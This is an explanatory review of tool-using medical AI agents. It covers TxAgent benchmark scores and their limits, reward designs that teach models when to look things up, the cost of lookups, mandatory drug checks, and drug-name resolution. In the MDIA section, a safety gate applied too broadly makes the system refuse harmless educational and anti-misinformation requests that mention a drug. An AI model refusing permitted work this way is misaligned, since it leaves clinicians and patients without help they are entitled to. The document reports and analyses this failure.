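Gao and colleagues compared TxAgent with larger models without tools on DrugPC and on TreatmentPC, which has 456 questions about choosing a treatment for a particular patient. Both tests focus on drugs that the FDA approved in 2024, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training. In the open-ended version, the model writes an answer before seeing the options, then picks the option that best matches it.

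| Model | DrugPC, options shown | DrugPC, open-ended | TreatmentPC, options shown | TreatmentPC, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TxAgent | 93.8% | 92.1% | 86.8% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4o | 76.4% | 66.3% | 74.1% | 61.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75.1% | 52.8% | 70.4% | 49.6% |

TxAgent's lead is largest when the answer options are hidden. Without them, GPT-4o loses about ten points on DrugPC, while TxAgent loses less than two because it can look up the answer.

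Two other models, WattTool-8B and ToolACE-8B, had the same tools. Their developers had also started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but had trained it mainly to write correct tool calls. On open-ended DrugPC questions they scored only 37% and 33%, far below GPT-4o without any tools. They often repeated the same call until they ran out of rounds, and gave no valid answer to 57% and 61% of the questions respectively. By these figures, both were right on about 84% of the questions they did answer, though those may have been the easier ones. Even so, much of TxAgent's advantage over them seems to come from continuing effectively after a disappointing result and stopping at the right time.

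TxAgent also scored almost the same on questions that used brand names (93.6%) as on those that used generic names (93.7%), probably in part because the mapping rules can search for both. When the researchers replaced the drug's name with a description, TxAgent identified the right drug only 60% of the time, compared with 56% for GPT-4o.

### Replacing the tools with a language model

TxAgent's score could come from the information in the databases or from the habit of breaking a question into steps. To separate the two, Gao and colleagues kept the agent and the questions the same but replaced the tools with a language model. This model received the tool's description and TxAgent's inputs, and replied from parametric memory. They instructed it not to answer questions it had no knowledge about.

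On DrugPC with the answer options shown, accuracy fell from 93.8% to 72.7% when GPT-4o replaced the tools and to 68.7% when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did. The agent still planned, made calls and read the replies, so the loss of 21 to 25 points came from the content of the replies.

GPT-4o scored 76.4% when it answered the same questions directly, so putting TxAgent in front of it made the result slightly worse. A doctor would have seen a full record of tool calls behind an answer that was less reliable than GPT-4o's direct reply.

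On TreatmentPC, the score fell from 86.8% to 67.1% with one stand-in and 74.8% with the other. The paper attributes the lower score to GPT-4o, but this conflicts with its remark that more advanced models did better, so the labels are probably swapped.

The choice of drugs makes the drop larger than it would be in everyday prescribing. A language model is likely to know little about a drug approved in 2024 and much more about clarithromycin and simvastatin. The test is good evidence that real lookups matter for new drugs, but it does not measure how much they add for the older, widely used drugs that make up most medication lists.

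### How far the scores can be trusted

GPT-4o wrote the DrugPC questions from FDA labels. TxAgent retrieves FDA labels to answer them, whereas GPT-4o, when tested, had to answer from memory. A high score shows that TxAgent can find the right passage and read it, but not whether the passage is correct or complete, because the answer key came from the same passage. The same question-writing system also produced TxAgent's 85,340 training questions, so they were similar in style to the test questions. The researchers kept the tested drugs out of the training data, but this could not remove the advantage of training on similar questions.

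Human experts reviewed the questions, but some of the answers marked correct are debatable. In one published sample, the model must choose which medicine to add to further lower the cardiovascular risk of a 60-year-old woman who has high blood pressure, has had a heart attack and takes a beta-blocker. The answer marked correct is ramipril, whose label lists this use. Aspirin is also an option. Doctors routinely give it after a heart attack, and nothing in the question indicates that she already takes it, so a model can lose the point for an answer that many doctors would accept.

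Drug interactions are only a small part of DrugPC, where they share a category of 515 questions with boxed warnings, contraindications and side effects. The paper gives no separate score for them. Questions with one correct option also don't measure how often TxAgent would warn about a harmless pair. The 92.1% score is therefore a poor guide to how often TxAgent would miss interactions or raise false alarms on a real medication list.

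The scoring method also affects the results. *An AI agent for treatment reasoning over a biomedical tool universe* (Gao, Noori and colleagues, 2026) introduced ATHENA-R1, a successor to TxAgent built on Qwen3-8B. Its supervised training data match TxAgent's in every published count, and it then went through reinforcement learning. On open-ended TreatmentPC questions, ATHENA-R1 scored 74.8% when it matched its own answers to the options and 82.9% when GPT-5 did the matching. TxAgent scored 75.0% when it matched its own answers, so the successor was no better on this measure.

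According to the 2026 paper, GPT-5 scored all the models compared with ATHENA-R1. However, the scores for DeepSeek-R1 (67.5%) and ToolACE-8B (13.4%) are identical to those in the 2025 paper, where each model matched its own answers. If the researchers reused the old figures, the comparison favours ATHENA-R1.

GPT-4o was already an old baseline by then. GPT-5 scored 72.2% on TreatmentPC without any tools, which would reduce TxAgent's lead from almost 14 points to about 3, although the two scores were calculated differently. On DrugPC, GPT-5 reached 76.9%, still 15 points behind TxAgent. A stronger model can make up much of the difference in choosing a treatment, but it still has trouble recalling detailed label facts about new drugs. Newer models may also have read about the drugs approved in 2024, which makes the benchmarks a less reliable test of how they handle unfamiliar material.

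Human evaluations are closer to clinical use, but they are small. In 110 comparisons, rare-disease experts preferred ATHENA-R1 for the traceability of its reasoning 95.5% of the time. They preferred it for the accuracy of its content 58.2% of the time and rated the two models equal in another 18.2% of comparisons. The other model was usually Qwen3-8B without ATHENA-R1's training or tools. The visible record of lookups evidently impressed the experts more than the improvement in content did.

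In one of the hospital cases, doctors were considering the antibiotic levofloxacin for a patient with a mechanical heart valve and an infected surgical wound. ATHENA-R1 identified the drug's interaction with warfarin, which the hospital had paused for her operation, as the main risk and proposed other antibiotics. The three physicians who rated this response gave it average scores of 2.75, 3.63 and 4.25 out of 5.

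### ToolUniverse after TxAgent

ToolUniverse was built for TxAgent, but other models can now use it too. In June 2025, the Harvard group behind TxAgent made the tools available through the Model Context Protocol (Zitnik Lab, *ToolUniverse*, 2025). A later paper, *ToolUniverse* (2025), presents the collection as a platform that any language model can use without further training. *From Models to Scientists* (Gao, Zhu and Zitnik, 2025) reported more than 600 tools that October. Zitnik Lab's *AI Agent Skills* now gives a figure of over 1,264 and offers ready-made procedures for tasks such as detecting drug side effects.

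However, a general-purpose model may make little use of such a library. Gao, Noori and colleagues also gave GPT-5 access to ATHENA-R1's 212 tools. When tool use was optional, GPT-5 called a tool on only 1% of the 456 TreatmentPC questions, or about five. Its score fell from 72.2% without tools to 66.9%, but five questions are too few for the tools' replies to explain the drop. The changed prompt may have affected the answers, or the drop may be partly due to chance. When the researchers required a call on every question, GPT-5 scored 70.2%, still no better than without tools.

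Gao, Noori and colleagues conclude that a model has to learn how to reason with what tools return. Their result is consistent with that explanation, but it covers only one model and one way of presenting the tools. Unlike GPT-5, ATHENA-R1 called tools on every question.

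## Training a model to decide when to look something up

A model underuses tools if it skips a call it needs, and overuses them if it makes a call for something it could answer or do without one. When tools were optional, GPT-5 hardly ever called one and ATHENA-R1 always did, so neither was deciding case by case.

The same model can make both mistakes. *From Knowing to Acting* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 1,076 general tasks not focused on medicine. A model needs no tool for 398 of them, such as translating or summarising a text. GPT-5 called one anyway on about 41% of these tasks, and the newer GPT-5.5 did so on about 67%. Yet GPT-5.5 often recognised that a task it used a tool for didn't need one. When the researchers asked it which tools the 398 tasks required, it correctly answered "none" for 68% of them.

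Reinforcement learning can directly train a model to decide when to look something up, and researchers have proposed several ways to do this. In most of the experiments described below, small models learn to answer general-knowledge questions with a search engine. None of the experiments covers drug interactions.

### Rewarding only the final answer

TxAgent learned by imitating finished examples. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts. It answers a training question several times, with or without tool calls, and a program compares each final answer with an answer key. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. In GRPO, a widely used version of the method, attempt i then receives the score

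A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R)

where R_i is the attempt's reward, and the mean and standard deviation cover all attempts at the same question. If six of eight attempts are right, each right one scores +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. Training makes everything the model wrote in an attempt more likely if the score is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Each tool call gets the same score as the attempt it belongs to. Suppose three attempts at the question about clarithromycin and simvastatin reach the right answer. In one, the model consulted the interaction database. In another, it relied on memory. In the third, it ran a web search about statins in general and ignored the results. All three receive a reward of 1. If other attempts at the question fail, training reinforces these three equally, including the pointless search. If every attempt succeeds, all the scores are zero and the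 model learns nothing from the question.

Unnecessary calls tend to accumulate under this reward. In *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement*, Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026) tracked questions that a small model could answer early in training with zero, one or two searches. Later in training, the model ran more searches on the same questions, and noisy results had turned some of its right answers into wrong ones. Released models also make unnecessary calls. In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to review 221 attempts at multi-step research tasks by two models from Alibaba's Qwen family. The reviewing model classified 68% of the calls as removable without breaking the chain of evidence.

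A model can also learn to call a tool for an irrelevant reason. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 500 factual questions, which benefit from a web search, and 500 maths problems, which benefit from running code. Every factual question carried a meaningless tag that looked like a web-index reference. After training, the model's search rate on school maths problems was 40.1% with the tag and 0.9% without it. Accuracy was almost the same (83.0% and 84.4%), so checking only the final answers would not have revealed the problem.

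The researchers ran each condition only once, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The effect appeared for web search, which the model had learned to use well, but not for running code, where the model had made little progress.

Training data from a hospital could contain similar patterns. If almost every question that needs a lookup came with a pasted medication list, the model might associate lookups with the list's layout and skip them when a doctor types the same drugs in a sentence. Yang and colleagues measured only unnecessary calls, so their results do not show how often this would happen.

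### Charging for calls

The simplest remedy is to make calls cost something. Gul, Cardie and Goyal (2025), in *MASH*, multiply the reward for a right answer by a search penalty:

R = r_acc × r_help

Here r_acc is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The penalty r_help compares m, the number of searches in the attempt, with n, the smallest number of searches in any correct attempt at the same question. They tried three versions:

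- Exponential: r_help = λ^(m−n), with λ set to 0.5 or 0.8 depending on the dataset.
- OTC, a formula from earlier work by Wang and colleagues: r_help = sin(mπ / (m+n)) if n is above zero. If n is zero, r_help is 1 for an attempt without searches and cos(mπ / (2m+c)) for any other, where c is the maximum number of searches, here five.
- OTC-Strict: the same as OTC, except that r_help is 0 for any attempt that searched when another attempt was right without searching.

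The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter model on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people typed into Google. The second column gives the reward for a right answer after one search when another attempt was right from memory, which earns a reward of 1.

| Penalty | Reward after one search | Answered from memory after training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTC | 0.90 | 0.2% | 59.8% |
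| Exponential, λ = 0.5 | 0.50 | 35.2% | 54.4% |
| OTC-Strict | 0 | 36.4% | 56.4% |

The mild penalty changed almost nothing. The harsher ones led models to answer about a third of the questions from memory instead of searching, and lowered accuracy by three to five points. The model trained with OTC-Strict chose sensibly which questions to answer from memory, getting 57.4% of them right, compared with 55.8% of those it searched for.

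The trained model's attempts to search can also be useful when the search tool is unavailable. Gul and colleagues removed the tool and counted any attempt to search as "I don't know". The OTC-Strict model tried to search on 85% of the questions that the untrained model always got wrong, but on only about 19% of those the untrained model always got right. During a database outage, a drug assistant could likewise decline to answer whenever it tried to search.

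Harsh penalties for searching can train a model to stop searching altogether. Gul and colleagues avoided this by first training the model on 1,000 examples with a random number of searches. Without that step, OTC-Strict produced a model that never searched on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two articles, and reached only 27% accuracy. Ye and colleagues saw a similar collapse when they trained a 27-billion-parameter model with Wang and colleagues' method. After 300 training steps, the model made about one tool call per hundred attempts.

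A very good tool caused the opposite problem, overuse. When Gul and colleagues replaced the search engine with a helper that always returned the right answer, every version of the model learned to use it for every question, even though the best strategy was still to answer known questions from memory. A reliable drug database might have the same effect, though constant lookups may not be a serious drawback in medicine.

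Yang and colleagues charge only for calls that another language model, GPT-5 Nano, judges unnecessary:

R = r_task − 0.5 × (number of unnecessary calls)

This almost eliminated the searches triggered by the irrelevant tag without reducing accuracy. However, two unnecessary calls cancel the reward for a right answer, and with three, a right answer earns less than a wrong answer given without any calls.

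The judge's instructions would also be unsuitable for medicine. They define a call as necessary only if a competent model could not answer correctly without it, and they explicitly list double-checking as unnecessary. A competent model can identify the dangerous interaction between clarithromycin and simvastatin without a lookup, so checking the pair would incur a 0.5 penalty, even though a hospital might want that check.

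Ye and colleagues set a separate call budget for each task. Before training, a language model studies a successful attempt and estimates the number of calls the task needs, B. It also lists the evidence that an attempt should collect. The reward is

R = V × [1 + 0.5 × tanh(γ(1 − u))]

u = S / B + (1 − Cov)

where S is the number of calls, with repeated calls counted twice, and Cov is the share of the listed evidence that appears in the tools' replies. V is 1 for a right answer. For a wrong answer it is a small partial credit that grows with Cov, kept low enough that a wrong answer can never earn more than a right one. The factor γ sets how strongly the reward depends on efficiency. It varies with a "low" or "high" effort tag in the prompt, so a user can later choose between fewer calls and more thorough work.

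Suppose a drug question has a budget of one call and one piece of required evidence. A right answer based on a successful lookup has u = 1/1 + 0 = 1. A right answer from memory has u = 0 + 1 = 1, because it collected no evidence. Both earn a reward of 1, so the model gains nothing by skipping the lookup.

On GAIA, a test of multi-step research tasks, the 27-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 51.3% with 10.7 calls per task to 57.4% with 5.2 calls at low effort. The 9-billion-parameter model cut its calls from 8.3 to 3.4 and kept almost the same success rate. More than half of that reduction came from attempts that had previously reached the 20-call limit, nearly all of which had failed anyway.

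The savings came with lower accuracy for the 9-billion-parameter model on all four additional benchmarks, which have simpler questions. On one of them, its success rate fell from 75.8% to 63.2% at low effort. Even on GAIA, the reviewing model classified 21% of the calls this model had stopped making as necessary.

### Finding out what the model already knows

Instead of changing the reward, Chen and colleagues test the model's memory during training. Their method, AKBE, has the model attempt each question both with and without tools. It then picks an example for the model to imitate:

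| Any right answer with tools? | Any right answer without tools? | Example to imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The right attempt with the fewest calls |
| Yes | Yes | A right attempt without tools |
| No | Yes | A right attempt without tools |
| No | No | None |

The full training loss is

L = L_GRPO + λ × L_AKBE, with L_AKBE = −Σ log π(y* | q)

where y* is the chosen example for question q, π is the probability the model gives to it, and λ is a small weight, 0.05 in the best setting. The second term is the same kind of loss that TxAgent's developers used, except that the examples come from the model itself and change as it learns.

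Across seven sets of factual questions, AKBE raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter model by 1.85 points and reduced its searches by 18%, compared with rewarding only the final answer. Wang and colleagues' penalty on calls reduced searches further but lowered accuracy by about four points on questions that needed several facts. Without the examples in which a tool was necessary, AKBE's accuracy also fell below that of ordinary training, because all the remaining examples taught the model to skip calls.

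Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, give separate credit to each step of an attempt. In their method, CARL, an added component called a critic estimates the probability that the attempt will end in a right answer. A step earns the change in that estimate:

A(step k) = V(s_{k+1}) − V(s_k)

where V(s_k) is the estimate before the step. For the last step, the actual reward of 1 or 0 replaces V(s_{k+1}). The invented example below shows how a good lookup can earn credit even if the final answer is wrong.

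| Step | Estimate before | Estimate or reward after | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send both drug names to the database | 0.55 | 0.90 | +0.35 |
| Summarise "contraindicated" as "use with caution" | 0.90 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| Give the wrong advice | 0.40 | 0 | −0.40 |

Rewarding only the final answer would have discouraged the lookup as well as the misreading. CARL also doesn't need a penalty for calls, because when the model already knows the answer, a lookup barely changes the estimate and gets almost no reward.

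The 7-billion-parameter CARL model used tools on 38.6% of the questions it could answer from memory, compared with 82.6% for a model trained by a standard method. It also answered more of these questions correctly (87.0% against 77.2%). It still used tools on 97.8% of the questions it could not answer from memory. However, when the model lost an answer that a search had found, the critic's estimate fell in only 72% of cases.

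The search engine mattered more than the training method on the hardest questions. When Kumar and colleagues gave the trained model a commercial search service, its accuracy on those questions rose from 30.4% to 45.0%.

Both papers define "known" loosely. Chen and colleagues count a question as known if at least one of eight attempts without tools is right, and Kumar and colleagues use one of five in their evaluation. This is reasonable for a question such as who directed a film, where a lucky guess is unlikely. But a model that guesses at random whether two drugs are safe together would be right at least once in eight attempts 99.6% of the time (1 − 0.5^8), and at least once in five attempts 96.9%.

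AKBE would treat a lucky guess as knowledge and train the model to imitate it. CARL is less vulnerable to this error because its critic estimates the probability of a correct answer. If the model has an even chance of guessing correctly, the estimate should start near 0.5, so a good lookup would raise it and earn credit.

### Calls that help, harm or change nothing

A separate program can also decide whether to run a call after the model has written it. To train one, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *ToolGate*, first measured what each call achieved. They studied a model that answers questions about images with tools for tasks such as reading text or finding objects. Immediately before and after each call, they made the model choose an answer. The 15,782 calls had these effects:

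- 11.8% changed a wrong choice to the right one.
- 9.9% changed the right choice to a wrong one.
- 78.3% did not change whether the choice was right, according to the study's classification of unchanged answers.

The net gain was only about two right answers per hundred calls. Part of the harm came from faulty tool output. In a sample of cases where the model had chosen correctly but the tool output was wrong, the model switched to a wrong answer 13.9% of the time. This figure is rough because the language models that labelled the sample often disagreed.

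Liu and colleagues trained ToolGate, a program that reads the conversation and the proposed tool call, then runs or blocks the call. It reduced calls from 2.73 to 1.00 per question without lowering average accuracy, even when its training data came from other benchmarks. Asking the model itself to judge whether a call was worthwhile raised calls to 5.88 per question and lowered accuracy from 70.8% to 60.0%.

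These counts do not transfer directly to drug databases. An image tool can misread a picture that the model interprets correctly, whereas an interaction database often contains facts the model lacks. The test would also miss any benefit a call brings several steps later. Liu and colleagues warn against substituting ToolGate for human oversight or specialist validation in high-stakes settings.

A lookup may be worth making even if it leaves the answer unchanged. If a model is right about drug interactions 98% of the time, even a perfect database can correct only 2% of its answers. Whether the other 98% of lookups are wasteful depends on how much harm the corrected errors would have caused.

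### When a lookup is worth its cost

Let p₀ be the probability of a wrong answer from memory, p₁ the probability of a wrong answer after a lookup, H the harm from a wrong answer, and c the cost of the call. The expected loss is p₀H without the lookup and p₁H + c with it. The lookup is therefore worthwhile if

(p₀ − p₁) × H > c

In words, the model should look something up if the expected reduction in harm exceeds the cost of the call.

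Suppose a lookup reduces the error rate from 2% to 0.5%, and one unit of harm equals the cost of one call. A wrong answer about a dangerous interaction might cause 10,000 units of harm, while one about a minor interaction might cause 10.

| | Dangerous interaction | Minor interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm from memory | 200 | 0.20 |
| Expected harm after a lookup | 50 | 0.05 |
| Reduction in harm | 150 | 0.15 |
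| Cost of the call | 1 | 1 |
| Worth looking up? | Yes | No |

Looking something up breaks even when a wrong answer would cause about 67 units of harm (1 / 0.015). The model is equally accurate in both columns, so its confidence alone is not enough to decide whether to look something up.

The penalty for a lookup should reflect more than computing time, because a lookup can also cause false alarms, as web search did in Henry and colleagues' test. Suppose a search reduces missed interactions by 1.5 percentage points but adds a false alarm to 10% of answers, and each false alarm causes 20 units of harm. False alarms then add an average of 2 units of harm per search. Searching is still clearly worthwhile for the dangerous interaction, where it prevents 150 units of harm, but the case for searching on the minor one becomes even weaker.

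### How a reward can teach a model to skip the wrong lookup

None of the five training methods gives more weight to errors that could cause more harm. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and each call costs w, the rule becomes

p₀ − p₁ > w

The formula no longer includes harm, so in the example the left side is 0.015 for both interactions. No single lookup penalty makes the model look up only the dangerous one, because a penalty below 0.015 makes it look up both and a penalty above 0.015 makes it skip both.

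The penalties in MASH are much higher than that. If at least one attempt in the group is right from memory, a right answer after one search earns a reward of 0.90 under the OTC penalty. With the error rates above, answering from memory then earns 0.98 on average and searching earns about 0.90 (0.995 × 0.90). Memory would remain the better choice until it was wrong more than 10% of the time, or about half the time with the exponential penalty at λ = 0.5. Such error rates may be acceptable for trivia, but not for drug combinations that can be fatal.

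A model could try to look up only the dangerous interactions, but it would first have to recognise them. In an example with 10,000 questions, 100 concern dangerous interactions and 9,900 concern minor ones, with the same error rates and harms as before.

| Policy | Calls | Expected harm | Harm plus cost of calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never look up | 0 | 21,980 | 21,980 |
| Always look up | 10,000 | 5,495 | 15,495 |
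| Look up all dangerous interactions and no others | 100 | 6,980 | 7,080 |
| Look up only the dangerous interactions the model already knows | 98 | 21,980 | 22,078 |

Selective lookup works best if the model recognises every dangerous interaction. In the last row, it recognises and looks up 98, all of which it would have answered correctly anyway. It mistakes the other two for minor, so it doesn't look them up and gets them wrong. The 98 lookups prevent no harm, and the result is slightly worse than never using the database.

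Real models probably fall between these two extremes. But the models Blotske and colleagues tested were poor at judging how serious an interaction is, so there is little support for using a model's estimate of the danger to decide which drug pairs to check.

Developers could instead use the severity ratings in a curated database to subtract more reward for a dangerous error. This may still fail with GRPO, because its formula divides by the spread of the rewards. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a question about a dangerous interaction, four from memory and four with a lookup. There is about a 90% chance that all eight are right (0.98^4 × 0.995^4), and their rewards then differ only by the penalty for the lookup. After the division, each attempt from memory scores +1 and each attempt with a lookup scores −1, however small the penalty is.

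Occasionally, one attempt from memory is wrong and loses 10,000 units. It then scores about −2.65, and the other seven attempts score about +0.38 each. On average, the attempts from memory score −0.38 and the lookups +0.38. This push toward lookups is weaker than the opposite push in the groups without errors, and it occurs far less often. Raising the harm to a million units would not strengthen it, because the division cancels the increase.

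Without the division, the average advantage of looking up would be 150 units of prevented harm minus 1 unit for the call, as the rule requires. Training could instead reward the lookup itself whenever the question involves a dangerous pair of drugs. Either approach would need testing on drug interactions, including pairs the model has not seen in training.

### Making the lookup mandatory

Alternatively, ordinary software can make the decision instead of the model. It can query the database whenever a question involves prescribing or combining medicines, and add the result to the model's input before it answers. MedGuard, the system for judging answers about medicines, also performed better with consistent retrieval.

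Checking for interactions often uses few resources, because one query to a database such as DrugBank can cover a patient's whole medication list. In the example above, if the penalty for a call were below 0.15 units, the rule would have the model look up even the minor interaction. There would then be little reason to train a model to make fewer calls, and reducing false alarms would matter more.

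A mandatory check can still cause harm if it applies too widely. In *MDIA*, Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026) describe a medical system that passes each question through several language-model steps. Its drug-safety gate compares medicines with the patient's condition before the system writes something a patient or clinician might act on, such as a prescription or discharge leaflet. The researchers tested the system on HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's collection of 525 cases from real conversations with clinicians.

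In one example, a user asks the system to translate advice to take loperamide for diarrhoea and paracetamol for a fever of 38.5 °C. Loperamide is contraindicated when diarrhoea comes with a fever, so a faithful translation could harm the patient. The gate makes the system refuse or add a warning in the language of the leaflet.

When Cruz and Rey-Blanco extended the gate to every type of task, the score fell by 13.8 points. The system began to refuse harmless requests that merely mentioned a drug, including educational requests and requests for help countering misinformation. They then limited the gate to text that someone might use for treatment and explicitly exempted discussion, such as talking points for a conversation with a colleague who believes vaccines cause autism. The limited gate raised the score by 2.2 points on the full set of 525 cases.

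The size of the drop is uncertain because it was measured on only 50 cases, which gives a score a standard error of about 7 points. Another change to the system appeared to add 3.4 points on 50 cases but lost 2.5 points on the full set. Still, over-refusal is a plausible explanation for a large drop.

The loss came mainly from what the system did after the check. Software could run the check on every question about medicines and let the model mention the result only when it matters to the request, so a mandatory lookup would not have to lead to a refusal or even a visible warning. This would still protect against skipped lookups, but the model could leave out a warning the doctor needs.

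The order of the calls can matter too. When Cruz and Rey-Blanco forced the model to make the drug-safety check its first tool call, the score fell again, which they attribute to the check displacing other evidence-gathering. Running the check separately, so that it doesn't count toward the model's limit on tool calls, might avoid this.

Even then, the software has to recognise that a question involves a medicine. If a doctor asks whether a patient can take ibuprofen with "her blood thinner", a rule that looks for drug names would find only ibuprofen and have no pair to check.

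## From a medication list to a correct query

To check ibuprofen against "her blood thinner", a system first has to identify that drug. The patient's record may list it as Coumadin, a brand of warfarin. Other entries may be misspelled or abbreviated, or may name a product that contains two drugs. Turning each entry into a name that the database recognises is called name resolution. The system then has to check every relevant pair of drugs with the right tool and the right inputs.

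### From names to identifiers

RxNorm, a catalogue from the US National Library of Medicine, gives each drug a standard name and a number. Ibuprofen is 5640, and a 200 mg ibuprofen tablet has a separate number, 310965. Systems that exchange these numbers don't depend on how anyone spelled the drug. Matching a written entry in a medication list to its number is the difficult part.

| Entry on the list | Active ingredients | What the system has to do |
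|---|---|---|
| Coumadin | warfarin | Translate a brand name |
| simvastatn | simvastatin | Correct a misspelling |
| clarithro | clarithromycin | Expand an abbreviation |
| Advil Sinus Congestion and Pain | ibuprofen, phenylephrine | Split a combination product |

If a system treats the product in the last entry as a single unknown drug, it misses the ibuprofen in it, which matters for a patient on warfarin. *GRAIN* (2026), a system that recommends medicines, avoids this by converting each product code in a hospital's prescriptions to an RxNorm number. It then follows RxNorm's links from the product to all its active ingredients.

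Brand names are a bigger problem in some countries than in others. Most Indian outpatient prescriptions do not state the active ingredient, according to *RxScribe Bench* (2026), a test of how well models read them. RxNorm covers drugs sold in the United States, so it may not list an Indian brand. A model may know the brand's active ingredient from its training, but it may also guess.

Even within the United States, a public catalogue can miss much of what clinicians write. Jiang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Treatment-Context Medication Evidence Across Clinic Notes and Structured EHR Medication History*, tried to match 5,360 mentions of medicines in clinic notes to standard labels:

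| Method | Correct label |
|---|---|
| Synonyms from public vocabularies, including RxNorm | 74.2% |
| Direct comparison with the project's labels | 81.3% |
| The same, after cleaning up punctuation and spacing | 86.7% |
| The same, plus a hand-made list of aliases | 93.6% |

The comparison favours the aliases, because the researchers used the same terminology to build the reference answers, most of which came from a language model. Even a 93.6% success rate would be too low for a long list. If errors were independent, a list of eight names would be entirely right only 59% of the time (0.936^8), or 19% of the time with direct comparison alone.

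The list may also be out of date. Jiang and colleagues compared the notes with the hospital's structured medication records. For 45% of the drug mentions in the notes, the structured record of the same visit listed neither that drug nor any other in the same broad class. Not all of these are gaps in the record, because some mentions were of medicines the doctor had stopped. But an agent that reads only the structured record may check a combination that the patient no longer takes.

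### Misspellings and near matches

*MixRx*, which predicts whether drugs strengthen or weaken each other's effects, includes a small test of lookup tables. Exact matching handled none of the misspelled names, and accepting partial matches raised this to 20%. Lookup worked for every synonym and acronym listed in PubChem, a public database of chemicals, and for no others.

*MixRx* proposes language models as the remedy and reports an average accuracy of 81.5% for its best model across clean and misspelled inputs. However, its published counts imply about 82% on clean inputs and only 59% on misspelled ones. The prompts also contained the numerical scores needed to classify each pair, so the model could answer without recognising the drug. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether a model can correct a misspelled drug name.

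Ordinary software can repair many misspellings by counting edits, the letters inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one word into another. Athauda-Arachchi, Athauda-Arachchi and Fernandopulle (2026), in *Nationwide analysis of medicine search behaviour and system performance*, studied 1.49 million searches on MediVerify, Sri Lanka's public medicines register. About 85% matched a registered name exactly, 10% were one edit away, 3% were two edits away and 2% were further off. Only about 1% of searches returned no results, in some cases because the register lacked a brand name.

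These figures measure how often the software found a match, not how often it found the right drug. MediVerify accepts a name up to five edits away, which is risky for an interaction check. Simvastatin is three edits from pravastatin, and clarithromycin is three edits from azithromycin. If a database lacked simvastatin, a search with this rule could match a correctly spelled "simvastatin" to pravastatin, which calls for different advice when the patient takes clarithromycin.

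A stricter matching rule produces fewer such errors but leaves more names unresolved. *An Interactive Platform for Unified Assessment of Drug-Drug Interactions* (2025) combined exact matching, a strict similarity threshold, DrugBank's synonyms and manual corrections. It linked 86.4% of the drug names in one dataset to DrugBank and left the rest unmatched. RxNorm's search service offers exact, normalised and approximate matching. The National Library of Medicine warns in *Approximate Matching in the RxNorm API* that the approximate search is less precise. A safer design would use the approximate search only to suggest names, and have the doctor confirm any that were not exact matches.

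Language models can catch drug names that rules miss, but they also make errors. *How Compliant is Sepsis Treatment?* (2026) describes a system that sorted 1,691 distinct drug entries from hospital records. Its pattern-matching rules were almost always right about names they contained but missed every synonym. A small version of MedGemma labelled 158 entries as antibiotics, compared with 141 for the rules, but labelled only 11 as vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), compared with 29 for the rules. A model could propose a standard name, and software could then check that the name exists in RxNorm. This check would catch an invented drug, but not a real drug that the patient doesn't take.

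### Asking when several names fit

Sometimes the entry does not contain enough information to choose. Sabel, Wingren and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Medication counseling with large language models* while building a pharmacy assistant for emergency contraceptive pills. The assistant has to compare a customer's allergies, illnesses and medicines with a table of reasons not to take each pill.

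At first, the model extracted the terms and wrote them directly into the tool call. When a customer's term resembled several entries, such as potato starch and corn starch, the model often chose the first, but sometimes it chose none or sent the customer's original wording. The researchers then added a tool that returns the most similar entries in the table. If the tool returns more than one, the model is supposed to ask the customer which one applies.

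One agent uses this tool with a similarity threshold of 0.6. A second agent repeats the match with a threshold of 0.8 before looking up which pills are safe. This stricter search can still correct "astma" to "asthma". A separate classification step handles conditions that can't be matched by spelling, such as coeliac disease, which belongs under "Severe Malabsorption Disorder".

Follow-up questions also cover entries that apply only under a condition. For example, the table lists asthma as a problem only if the customer takes glucocorticoids for it, which few customers would think to mention. Sabel and colleagues describe how the failure arose, but they did not formally evaluate the assistant, so their account does not show how often the failure still occurs.

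A shortlist may not include the right name. In *AskGLP1* (2026), which studies patients' accounts of weight-loss and diabetes drugs, software found ten candidate terms for each reason a patient gave for taking a drug. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna then chose one or none. Human annotators who saw the same ten agreed with 89% of its choices. Accuracy fell to 81% when the researchers also counted cases where the shortlist lacked the right term. The task concerned reasons for treatment, but a shortlist of drug names could hide errors in the same way.

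### Counting the pairs

Each of n drugs can pair with n − 1 others. Multiplying the two numbers counts every pair twice, so the number of pairs is

n(n − 1) / 2

Eight drugs form 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs, and each pair needs a check. If the doctor only wants to know whether one new drug is safe with seven existing ones, seven checks are enough. The other 21 pairs were already on the list, though possibly nobody has ever checked them.

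Combination products increase the number of ingredient pairs. If one of eight products contains two active ingredients, the list has nine ingredients and 36 pairs, including the pair within that product.

Some databases accept the whole list in one query and generate the pairs automatically. Others accept only two drugs at a time, so the agent must decide which pairs to send. Suppose a patient takes warfarin, simvastatin, clarithromycin, ibuprofen, lisinopril, metformin, omeprazole and levothyroxine. The agent recognises the first three as frequent causes of interactions and queries every pair that includes at least one of them. This takes 18 calls and leaves 10 of the 28 possible pairs unchecked, although the log looks thorough.

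The agent has skipped the ten pairs among the other five drugs. One of these is ibuprofen with lisinopril, a blood pressure medicine. Ibuprofen can weaken lisinopril's effect, and together they can harm the kidneys. The database may have an entry for this pair, but the agent didn't query it. The agent chose the pairs from parametric memory, so it didn't look up interactions it failed to recall.

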